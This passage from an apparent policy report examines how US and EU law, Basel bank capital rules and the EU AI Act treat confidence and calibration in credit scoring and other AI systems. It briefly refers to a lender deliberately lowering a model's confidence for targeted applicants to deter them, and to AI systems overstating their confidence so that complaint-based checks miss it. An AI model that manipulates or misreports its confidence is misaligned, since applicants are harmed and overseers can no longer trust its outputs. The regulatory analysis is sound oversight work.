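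In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give applicants specific reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders not to pick a reason from a sample form unless it was the real one. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal had limited effect because the official comments still require reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, explains how lawyers can keep using all 67 documents that the agency withdrew that day in court (NCLC, 2025).

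### A score without a margin of error

If the refusal relied even partly on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties. Section 1681m of the U.S. Code requires the lender to give Maria the credit score it used. *§ 1681g. Disclosures to consumers* lists what the disclosure must contain: the score, the range of possible scores, the date, the source and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or up to five if the number of recent credit enquiries was one of them. The list does not include a margin of error.

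It includes no probability either, although the Act defines a credit score as a tool for predicting how likely someone is to default or behave in some other way. If Maria's score is 640 on a scale from 300 to 850, she can't tell whether that means a 5% or a 15% chance of default. The sepsis risk categories described earlier have the same problem.

Applicants for home loans also get a notice that scores can change over time and that credit records may vary from one company to another. This warns them about errors and changes in the data, but a score calculated from perfect records can still be a poor prediction. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation manual for bank examiners, gives a plainer warning that scores are simplifications that can only approximate risk.

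People who get a loan may learn a little more than people who don't. US lenders generally have to notify borrowers who get worse terms because of their credit reports. The CFPB's *§ 1022.74 Exceptions* lets lenders instead send each borrower a notice about their score, with a graph or statement comparing it with other people's. The comparison shows how the borrower ranks, but not how likely people with that score are to default.

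If no score is available, the lender can use a version of the notice that says so and explains that the usual cause is too little information about the borrower's credit history. The missing score resembles abstention, and the lender has to report it in plain words. But the notice is for people who receive credit, so Maria, who was refused, wouldn't get it.

The same rule covers lenders that combine several scores. Suppose three companies score a borrower at 610, 650 and 690, and the lender uses the average. The 80-point spread would be a rough but useful sign of uncertainty, yet the lender only has to disclose one of the three scores.

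### When the method must be sound

Regulation B also defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system. In the CFPB's text, such a system has to meet four conditions:

1. Its data come from comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
2. Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests.
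3. Its developers used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as necessary to maintain its predictive ability.

CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* explains that these conditions only determine whether a system may use age as a predictive factor. Even a system that meets them must not count old age against an applicant. If a lender's system doesn't use age, Regulation B doesn't require it to meet the conditions, so the lender has to give Maria reasons but doesn't necessarily have to use a validated method.

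For lenders that do have to revalidate, the comment suggests calculating the delinquency rate (the share of borrowers behind on payments) for each range of scores. This is close to a reliability diagram, except that a score without a stated probability gives the lender nothing to compare the rate with. Suppose the rates in three score ranges were 12%, 6% and 3% when the lender built the system, and are now 20%, 10% and 5%. The lender could argue that the system still ranks borrowers as well as before. But if the lender had told people in the middle range that their risk was 6%, that figure would now clearly be too low.

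Other US rules require direct testing of scoring models. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, must consider a credit score model's accuracy, reliability and record of predicting defaults before they approve it, under a rule from their regulator, FHFA (2019). Bank supervisors also check some lenders' default estimates against actual defaults. Maria's refusal notice doesn't have to include the results of these tests.

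### The European right to an explanation

Now suppose Maria lives in Germany and her bank refuses her because of a score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can make them in certain cases, such as when a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. The GDPR also gives her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

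A credit bureau can owe these duties even if it only calculates the score and the bank decides whether to lend. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in case C-634/21 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The bureau in that case, SCHUFA, had given a refused applicant a score and a general outline of its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. If only the bank's decision counted, the bureau could withhold an explanation that the bank was unable to give.

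In February 2025, the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

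The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. Maria might learn that she would have passed with two more years of credit history. This is more useful than the US reason "length of credit history", but it doesn't show how sure the system was. Someone can miss the pass mark by one point with twenty years of records, or by fifty points with only eight months of records.

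Neither ruling requires the company to state a margin of error. A recital to the GDPR, which guides interpretation but isn't binding by itself, says that companies should use appropriate statistical procedures for profiling and minimise the risk of errors. So European law also addresses methods, but doesn't require companies to tell applicants how well those methods work.

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. EU countries must apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and request a review of the decision. A lender that refuses someone after such an assessment must tell them about the automated processing and how to contest the result. The EU AI Act separately treats credit scoring as a high-risk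 use.

The directive requires the explanation to include the "logic and risks involved" in the automated processing, but doesn't define these risks. A court could decide that they include the chance that a score is wrong, especially for someone with little credit history. But it could also accept a general warning that automated assessments sometimes make mistakes, from which Maria would learn nothing about her own score.

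### Applicants marked "uncertain"

The lender's system might also mark Maria "uncertain" and send her to a human reviewer instead of approving or refusing her. The official comments on Regulation B cover this situation, which they call a "gray band". What the lender must tell her depends on what happens next.

| Outcome in the United States | What the lender owes the applicant under Regulation B |
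|---|---|
| The reviewer approves the loan | Notice of the approval |
| The reviewer refuses it | Reasons from both the score and the review |
| The lender offers a smaller loan and she accepts | Notice of the offer, but no reasons |
| The lender asks for documents in writing and she does not reply | Nothing further |
| She expressly withdraws | No notice, though the lender must keep its records |

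Sending Maria's application to review is not a refusal, so it doesn't entitle her to reasons. The 30-day limit still applies once her application is complete, but if the lender asks for more documents, the application isn't complete until they arrive. In theory, a lender could ask on day 30, allow two weeks for a reply and take another 30 days to decide, 74 days in all. But the comments tell lenders to contact applicants promptly about missing information, so a lender would struggle to defend waiting until day 30.

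If Maria gives up, the lender doesn't have to refuse her application or give her reasons, which is what the lender in the false-doubt experiment wanted. But a lender can't cite missing information as the reason for a refusal if it already had enough data to decide. The altered model's predictions for the targeted applicants were accurate, so an investigator could argue that the lender had enough data.

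Extra checks can also be unlawful discrimination. Regulation B's ban covers information requirements and investigation procedures as well as refusals, so a lender may not demand more documents from someone because of their race or sex. The imaginary lender targeted people under 35, among other criteria. A statistically sound system may consider age, but the lender probably wouldn't qualify for that exception because it lowered the system's confidence deliberately rather than basing it on data about who repays. The comments also note that lenders could treat people differently when they combine scoring with individual discretion, as when a person reviews uncertain cases.

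Applicants now have a weaker case if the extra doubt is accidental. Regulation B used to include an "effects test", which let people challenge a neutral-looking practice because it harmed a protected group. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* reports that a rule issued on 22 April 2026 removed this test and stated that the Act does not recognise such claims. The rule's effective date was 21 July, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Berry (2026) reported in August, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing these claims. If a system accurately reports doubt about thin files, and one ethnic group has more of them, its members may face more reviews without a claim that these agencies recognise.

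Courts may still overturn the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The CFPB's summary of the April rule mentions no change to the duty to give reasons, so Maria's rights after an actual refusal appear unchanged.

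European law offers applicants human review as a protection. If the reviewer really makes the decision and doesn't rely heavily on the score, Article 22 may no longer apply. The Consumer Credit Directive would still cover Maria, because it applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing. However, it also allows a lender to grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed, so serious doubt can be a lawful reason to refuse.

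An auditor in either place should count lapsed and withdrawn applications as well as refusals. If one group drops out far more often after being asked for documents, the auditor should test whether the system's low confidence about that group is justified.

### Whether to tell applicants about the doubt

The best argument for telling applicants how uncertain their estimates are is that an uncertain estimate and a high risk call for different responses. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose probability of default, the estimated chance of failing to repay within a year, is above 8%. It puts both Maria and a man with fifteen years of records at 10%. His records are detailed, so more documents would barely change his estimate. Maria's 10% is an average over people who look alike on paper, of whom three-quarters have a 4% risk and the rest a 28% risk. With better information, the lender would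 accept most of them. If Maria knew this, she would have good reason to send bank statements or proof that she pays her rent.

Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, in *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), found that US credit scores predict default less precisely for historically underserved groups, mainly because their thinner credit files contain less useful information. They estimated that equally precise scores would cut the disparities in mortgage approval rates by about half.

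A statement of doubt would also give Maria something to contest. US law lets her dispute inaccurate or incomplete entries in her credit report, but her report may contain no errors. Repaying a loan from another lender wouldn't prove that the 10% risk estimate was wrong. She could more reasonably object that the lender based its decision on only eight months of evidence, if she knew how much the limited evidence had affected the result.

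There are serious objections to legally requiring lenders to report doubt. A notice that said "10% risk, 60% confidence" would confuse many people, and some would take the 60% as their chance of approval. Applicants who learned which documents reduce doubt might send only the favorable ones. Lenders could also raise the confidence figure to discourage complaints or lower it to justify delays. The requirement itself might make a slow review seem more acceptable.

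Percentages might confuse applicants, which is a good reason to avoid them, but a lender could use a plain sentence, such as "We had too little information about you, and a year of rent payments might change our decision." The US notice about missing scores shows that a rule can require something similar. To discourage delay, the rule could set a firm deadline for reviewing applicants the lender is uncertain about and require lenders to report lapsed applications alongside refusals.

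Regulators and auditors would have more use for the confidence figure than applicants would, because they can compare thousands of figures with actual repayments. A lender has no repayment records for people it rejects, so it could approve a small random sample of the applicants it is unsure about and would otherwise turn away, accepting some extra defaults, to check whether its doubts were justified.

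## Bank capital rules: default probabilities checked against defaults

Under international standards called Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, a large bank can calculate how much capital it needs from its own estimates of how likely borrowers are to default. Capital is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. A bank that reports lower default risk needs less capital, so supervisors make it test its estimates against actual defaults. Researchers who measured how well this works found that banks still understated their risks.

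### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

Each estimate is a one-year probability of default (PD). Under Basel II's standard approach, a bank needed at least €8 of capital for an unsecured €100 loan to any company without a credit rating, however risky the company was. Under the internal ratings-based approach, the amount depends on the bank's own PD for that company:

capital per euro lent = L × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × M

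L is the share of the loan that the bank would lose in a default, R measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together, and M adjusts for the length of the loan. Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. The longer of the two terms in the brackets is the default rate in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. For a PD of 2%, this rate is about 19%. The formula then subtracts the PD because the bank should cover an average year's losses from its income and reserves. Regulators set R. They also set L in the "foundation" version, while the bank estimates it in the "advanced" version.

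Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, calculated how much less capital a bank needs when it reports a lower probability of default. An unsecured €100 loan needed €5.19 of capital at a probability of 0.38%, the median in their German data, and €6.09 at 0.54%. A bank that reported the lower figure on €10 billion of such loans would need €90 million less capital.

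For ordinary borrowers, a lower PD always means a lower capital requirement, so the capital formula, unlike the Brier score, does not reward honesty. A bank that understates its PDs loses money when borrowers default, but it would have lost the same money on those loans with honest estimates. The incentive to be accurate has to come from the supervisor's checks or from the bank's own need to know which loans are worth making.

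### How supervisors check the estimates

The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires a bank to get permission before it uses a model for this purpose. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, explains in its guide to internal models how it interprets the law (ECB, 2026).

To estimate default probabilities, a bank sorts its borrowers into grades and starts from the long-run average default rate. Without further rules, it could get a low average by using data from a boom. The ECB therefore expects the average to include a representative share of bad years, which the bank identifies from at least 20 years of economic indicators. The bank should also calculate the average for 2008 to 2018, a period that includes the financial crisis, and justify its own long-run average if that is lower.

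The bank then adds a margin of conservatism for possible errors in the estimate. The margin should be larger for a grade with few borrowers or a short history. Suppose a grade's default rate has averaged 2% over ten years. If defaults are independent, the standard error of that average is 0.31 percentage points with 200 borrowers a year and 0.10 points with 2,000. A bank that added one standard error would use 2.31% for the small grade and 2.10% for the large one. The ECB doesn't prescribe this rule, but any rule of this kind gives the bank a financial reason to collect more data.

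At least once a year, the bank must compare its estimated default probabilities with actual defaults (back-testing). It also checks how well the model ranks borrowers by risk (discrimination). The staff who validate the model must be able to challenge its developers independently and must have their own access to the data. Important models need a full validation at least every three years. If a bank calibrates several grades together, the ECB treats gaps between predicted and actual defaults as systematic when they run in the same direction across several neighbouring grades, even if each gap is small enough to be chance.

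Banks can use machine learning, but the ECB expects them to show that the extra complexity is worthwhile. They have to keep enough records for someone to rebuild the model, including the random numbers that started its training. If a model updates itself, the bank must stop material changes from taking effect automatically and watch for small changes that add up to a material one.

Basel's later reforms, agreed in 2017, also limit how far a bank's own models can lower its capital requirement. That requirement depends on the bank's risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans more heavily than safe ones. Under the "output floor", a bank that uses its own models must count its risk-weighted assets as at least 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. If the standard approach gives €100 billion and the models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. With a capital requirement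 of 8% of risk-weighted assets, it must then hold €5.8 billion instead of €4.8 billion. The EU's 2024 legislation phases the floor in, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030.

The floor works even if nobody discovers that a PD is too low. But it also raises the capital requirement for a bank whose loans really are safe, and it has no effect on a bank that understates its risks while staying above the floor.

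### What a back-test can detect

Suppose a bank assigns 1,000 borrowers a default probability of 2%, and so expects 20 defaults. If the estimate is correct and defaults are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 4.4, and there is about a 5% chance of 28 or more defaults. A supervisor who accepts that risk of a false alarm would reject the estimate if 28 or more borrowers defaulted.

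If the true probability is 2.5%, a quarter higher than the bank reports, the expected number of defaults is 25 and the bank has a 70% chance of passing. Even if the true probability were 3%, the bank would pass about one year in three. With 10,000 borrowers, the test would detect a true probability of 2.5% about 96% of the time, but a grade of large companies may have far fewer than 1,000 borrowers.

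Defaults are not independent, because a recession hurts many borrowers at once. Suppose 1% of a bank's 1,000 borrowers default in four years out of five and 6% in the fifth. The bank's estimate of 2% matches the average, but it fails the test in the bad year, when about 60 borrowers default. To keep false alarms to 5% of years, the supervisor would have to raise the limit to about 66 defaults. The bank would then pass in 83% of years even if the true risk were a quarter higher every year, because a good year would bring only 12 or 13 defaults.

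The capital formula makes its own assumption about how strongly defaults cluster. The test is even weaker with the value of R that the formula uses for companies with a PD of 2%.

| Assumption about defaults | Defaults needed to reject a PD of 2% | Chance of passing if the true average is 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 28 | 70% |
| One bad year in five | 66 | 83% |
| Clustered as in the capital formula | 66 | 92% |

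More years of data help, but recessions limit how much. If defaults were independent, pooling five years would cut the chance of passing from 70% to about 22%. But five years may include one recession or none, and the result depends heavily on whether there was one. The ECB therefore has good reason to insist on long-run averages, though a model that matched defaults ten years ago may not match them now.

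### What banks reported when capital depended on it

Behn and colleagues used the German central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 adopted the internal ratings-based approach, moving their loans to it one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved the models. During the change, a bank reported default probabilities both for loans where the figure determined its capital and for loans where it did not. A company could also have one kind of loan from one bank and the other kind from another.

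For the same company in the same year, banks' estimated probabilities of default (PDs) were 22 to 29% lower on loans where the PD affected capital requirements. PDs on those loans averaged 1.8% over the whole period, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of the loans defaulted each year. On the other loans, PDs averaged 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% defaulted each year. The recession can't easily explain the underestimates, because the same banks did not underestimate defaults on the other loans. The models that determined capital were slightly better at ranking borrowers by risk, so a supervisor who checked only the ranking would have missed the underestimates.

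Behn and colleagues also divided the loans under the new approach into four equal groups by reported PD. The last two columns show the capital needed for an unsecured €100 loan.

| Reported PD | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the reported PD | Capital, using reported PDs | Capital, using actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
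| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

PDs were understated most where a small reduction in PD saved the most capital. Sorting loans by reported PD exaggerates this pattern somewhat, because more of the estimates that are too low by accident end up in the lowest group. But accidental errors alone would have made PDs in the highest group too high, and those PDs were also too low. By a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the required capital for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

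The banks may well have known that the loans were riskier than they reported. They charged an average of 8.8% interest on them, compared with 7.9% on the other loans, although Behn and colleagues could work out interest rates for only a small part of the sample. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain, also reported lower default probabilities for the same company.

Behn and colleagues discuss more innocent explanations and do not accuse the banks of fraud. Banks did not cut the PDs of existing customers when a portfolio moved to the new approach. The problem was worse for newer loans, and a "winner's curse" could explain part of that. If a company borrows from whichever bank is most optimistic about it, each bank ends up lending to companies whose risk it has underestimated. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but think the interest rates suggest the banks knew their PDs were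 too low. A customer who buys the AI system with the highest stated confidence similarly risks picking the one that overstates its confidence most.

Supervisors had approved these models and banks had to validate them every year, but supervisors assessed the models one at a time, and a single bank could have too few defaults to reveal the error. The group with the lowest PDs contained about 59,500 loan records across the banks. The banks' estimates implied some 36 defaults in this group, and about 315 occurred. A single bank with 200 such borrowers would expect 0.12 defaults in a year and have about one on average. A 5% test would reject its estimate only if two or more borrowers defaulted, so the bank would pass roughly seven times in ten even if defaults were independent. Supervisors also had no data on the interest rates.

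American evidence supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied 15 large banks in syndicated loans, which several lenders share, between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's PD for a borrower with the median PD among the banks in the same syndicate. One bank's PDs were 25% below the median on average and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower PDs, by about 0.07 points for each percentage point of difference in the capital ratio. The link was stronger for large loans and for private companies, about which outsiders know less.

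Plosser and Santos did not compare the PDs with defaults, so they can't show which banks were right. The link also appeared when they compared the same bank at different times, which would not be explained by banks with little capital always being more relaxed about risk. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, connects differences in the PDs that banks report to the Federal Reserve with the banks' models and private information as well as their incentives. One unusually low PD is therefore weak evidence of a motive, much weaker than a pattern across many loans.

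The German data end in 2012, before the ECB became the supervisor of the largest banks and before the European Banking Authority (EBA) issued detailed guidelines on estimating PDs. The EBA (2017) said the guidelines aimed to reduce unjustified differences between banks' models and restore trust in them. Banks may understate PDs less under the newer rules. But supervisory approval and yearly validation were already in place in Germany during the study, and they did not prevent the understatement.

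### New American guidance on models

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 document that contained US supervisors' general advice on testing models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still recommends comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes, including by back-testing, and considering recalibration if the errors persist. It applies the same principles to models bought from vendors, even if the vendor withholds the code or data.

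The guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

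The new guidance covers ordinary statistical models and some AI, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast. A bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications therefore gets no specific advice on testing the model's confidence, only a reminder that its own risk management should determine the controls. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative AI and AI agents.

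### What would work for other AI systems

A default probability refers to a clearly defined event, and the bank eventually learns whether it happened, whereas many AI errors go unnoticed. Suppose a system states 90% confidence in every answer but is right only 80% of the time, and users notice and report half of its errors. The company will record errors in 10% of answers, the rate that 90% confidence implies. A regulator who back-tested the system against complaints would find it well calibrated. To find the real error rate, someone would have to check a random sample of all answers, including those that drew no complaints.

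The banking approach fits best where the correct answer becomes known without extra effort, as when a later biopsy shows whether a diagnosis was right. AI developers can run a new version on thousands of cases with known answers in a day, while a bank has to wait a year to find out who defaults. A rule that required fresh calibration results before each major update would therefore be less burdensome than it sounds. The results would still need to be interpreted cautiously, because one fault in a widely used model can cause many errors at once, much as a recession causes many defaults.

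A margin of conservatism could also carry over to AI systems if it is clear which direction is cautious. A provider whose system got 90 of 100 test answers right might subtract one standard error and report 87% confidence. In medicine, neither direction is always safe, since overstating a risk can lead to harmful treatment and understating it can delay needed treatment. A device maker would do better to report the estimate and its uncertainty separately.

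Following the example of the output floor, a regulator could set a minimum level of human review for companies that let confident outputs skip it. People would have to check at least 5% of those outputs, chosen at random, whatever confidence the system reports. The company would then gain less from overstating confidence, and the checks would help detect overstatement by showing how often confident outputs are wrong. If several companies use the same system, the regulator should pool their results, since the German banks' understatement of default probabilities was much easier to see across 45 banks than at any one of them.

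A regulator could also compare what a company reports with what it does, as Behn and colleagues did with interest rates. If a company reports 99% confidence but sets aside enough money to compensate one customer in twenty, the regulator should ask why.

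## The EU AI Act: whether conformity assessment should test calibration

Capital rules specifically require banks to compare their default estimates with actual defaults. The EU AI Act of 2024 covers AI in many more fields, including credit scoring and medical diagnosis, but none of its provisions mentions calibration. It does require high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", which a regulator could interpret to include accurate confidence figures. No regulator has had to decide yet, because the requirement does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

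### From development to sale

The Act puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and then puts it on the market. An organisation that uses the system, such as a lender, is a deployer. One company can be both. The route to market for a high-risk system has five steps:

1. The provider meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight and accuracy.
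2. It writes technical documentation showing how the system meets them. Annex IV lists the contents.
3. It completes a conformity assessment, either by checking the system itself or by having an outside body check it.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules.
5. After the sale, the provider monitors the system. National market surveillance authorities can demand its documentation and data, and can generally fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

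Providers of credit-scoring systems carry out their own conformity assessments. Credit scoring is one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and under *Article 43*, which the European Commission reproduces online, providers of most listed systems assess themselves without a notified body (an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products). *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the procedure, shows that the provider checks its own quality management and documentation. The company that built the system therefore decides whether its tests were good enough, and no outsider has to see the results before the sale. After the sale, the country's financial supervisor is normally responsible for overseeing a bank's scoring system, and it may already know how to test default estimates.

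Medical AI gets more outside scrutiny. EU device law requires a notified body to assess most diagnostic software, and that requirement also makes the software high-risk under the AI Act if it uses AI. The notified body then checks the software against the Act's requirements as part of the device assessment. Under *Annex VII* of the AI Act, it can ask for more tests, and run its own if the provider's are inadequate. It could insist on a calibration curve for a program that displays risk estimates, even though no article of the Act requires one.

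The requirements were due to apply in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were late. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but if public authorities use it, it must comply by August 2030. The exemption also covers new copies of an old system, so a private lender could buy a copy in 2029 of a system that nobody had assessed under the Act.

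According to the German technology association VDE, a substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, but a change that the provider planned and documented in advance does not. A provider could plan regular recalibration this way, which would make it easier to keep confidence figures accurate. But the original assessment would then have to cover the recalibration method, since nobody would assess the result of each recalibration.

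How the Act applies to medical AI may still change. The European Union's 2026 regulation took machinery out of the Act's main regime, so the Act's requirements will reach machinery only through machinery law. The regulation left medical devices in, though the Commission had proposed in December 2025 to move them out too, in a separate reform of device law. The 2026 regulation also tells the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives equal protection, and allows it to limit the Act's requirements there, including those on accuracy. If the Commission decided that device law's rule on limits of accuracy gave equal protection, any calibration test for medical AI would have to come from device law, which doesn't specifically require one.

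### What the provisions require

Article 15 contains the EU AI Act's main rules on accuracy, but it does not mention calibration, confidence or uncertainty. Other provisions affect confidence figures without mentioning them.

| Provision | What it requires | Consequence for confidence figures |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance | The provider may choose a calibration limit but does not have to |
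| Article 12 | Automatic logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system | No general duty to log confidence |
| Article 13 | Instructions that give the level of accuracy and help deployers interpret outputs | A displayed percentage may need an explanation |
| Article 14 | Human overseers who can interpret outputs and override them | Misleading figures would make this harder |
| Article 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, declared in the instructions | May include calibration, depending on the system's task |
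| Annex IV | The metrics used, why they are appropriate, and signed test reports | An authority can ask why the provider left calibration out |

Whether conformity assessment should test calibration depends largely on what "accuracy" means. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) note that the Commission's request for technical standards defines it as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". The request distinguishes this from statistical accuracy, the share of answers that are right.

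Under this definition, calibration can be part of accuracy. A system meant to estimate the chance of default performs badly if it states 5% for a group of applicants of whom 10% default, though the same error may do no harm if the system is only meant to rank them. But the Act judges a system by the purpose its provider has declared. A provider could call the output a "risk score" from 0 to 100, state that it is not a probability and leave calibration out of its tests. Lenders would then have to work out for themselves what chance of default each score implies.

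The best argument that the Act already requires calibration comes from Articles 13 and 14. Deployers must be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. A system that reports 80% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time would mislead them. A regulator could reasonably object, but the provider could satisfy the objection by removing the confidence figure instead of correcting it. A rule that applies only to displayed probabilities gives companies a reason to hide them, as the FDA's earlier guidance on decision software did.

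The rules on logs have a gap too. Checking calibration after sale requires both the confidence figure and the outcome. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so a company that kept them only that long could delete a one-year default estimate before anyone knew whether the borrower would default within the year. A bank should not lose its estimates this way, because the storage period must also suit the system's purpose and banks have their own record-keeping duties. The risk is greater for a system that predicts, for example, whether a student will finish a degree, because the outcome may take years and no banking law applies.

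### Standards

The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Providers may use other methods, but must show that those methods are good enough.

CEN and CENELEC, the bodies writing the standards, planned a single standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, but have since split it into two projects, prEN 18229-4 and prEN 18229-5. They have published EN 18286 on quality management, but it covers how a company organises its work, and a well-organised company can still sell a badly calibrated system.

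Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, writing before the split, expected the accuracy standard to cover how to choose, measure and validate metrics and what to document, but to leave the difficult judgements to providers. Standards bodies usually avoid questions of value, and researchers do not agree on acceptable error rates for so many different uses. If they are right, the standard might include calibration as something for providers to consider without setting a required result.

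Providers who want guidance sooner can turn to older documents. ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022 is an international specification for assessing classifiers. Its replacement will also cover other tasks, such as predicting quantities and making recommendations, according to AAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*. A German specification, DIN SPEC 92005, deals directly with measuring uncertainty in machine learning. Neither is a harmonised standard, so following either doesn't create a presumption of compliance.

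### Requiring models to estimate their uncertainty

Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024), in *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI*, argue that general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, should have to estimate their own uncertainty. They find a use for these estimates under every requirement for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15. Providers could use low confidence to find likely errors and faulty training data. The technical documentation could include calibration plots, the logs could record each confidence figure, and human overseers could concentrate on doubtful answers.

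One method they describe is an ensemble. The developer trains the same kind of model several times, typically five, from different random starting points, and compares the predictions. If M models give the predictions p₁ to p_M, their average and variance are

μ = (1/M) × Σᵢ pᵢ

σ² = (1/M) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − μ)²

Suppose five credit models estimate the risk of default for Maria, who has only eight months of credit history, at 4%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 16%. The average is 10% and the standard deviation is 4.6 percentage points. For a man with fifteen years of records, the models give 9%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 11%, which also averages 10% but has a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. The lender can see from the spread that the estimate for Maria is much less certain.

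The dilemma in the title is that a developer could face stricter rules because it used extra computation to try to make its product safer. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its provider then has extra duties, including tests against deliberate attacks. A model that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train would fall well below that threshold, but if the developer trained five such models to measure uncertainty, the total would be 1.5 × 10²⁵, above it. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova ask whether regulators should exclude this extra computation from the total.

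This problem is probably narrower than the paper suggests, because the Act's computing threshold counts only training. Monte Carlo dropout, another method the paper describes, runs one model 10 to 50 times with random parts switched off, and most of the extra computation happens when people use the model. Asking a model the same question repeatedly adds no training computation, and correcting its confidence figures after training takes very little. The leading developers already exceed the threshold with a single model, while a typical credit-scoring model is far too small to approach it.

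A more serious weakness is that requiring confidence figures does not make them accurate. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova acknowledge that uncertainty estimates are not guaranteed to be good, especially when new cases differ from the training data. Most language models can already state a confidence figure when asked, and the figure is usually too high. If a rule required such figures without testing them, overseers would receive more of them without any better reason to trust them.

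### Choices that a test involves

A regulator who wanted a calibration test would have to make the four choices that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify for accuracy tests in general: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and what result to accept. Their main example is software for detecting melanoma. One app claimed 99.8% accuracy, but if two people in 1,000 have melanoma, a program that tells everyone they don't have it is also right 99.8% of the time. A program that gave everyone a 0.2% risk would be perfectly calibrated, so a rule would also have to cover discrimination, meaning how well a program separates people who have melanoma from people who don't.

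Combining several metrics into one score can hide what matters. The F1 score, for example, combines precision (P), the share of flagged patients who have melanoma, with recall (R), the share of melanomas that the program finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

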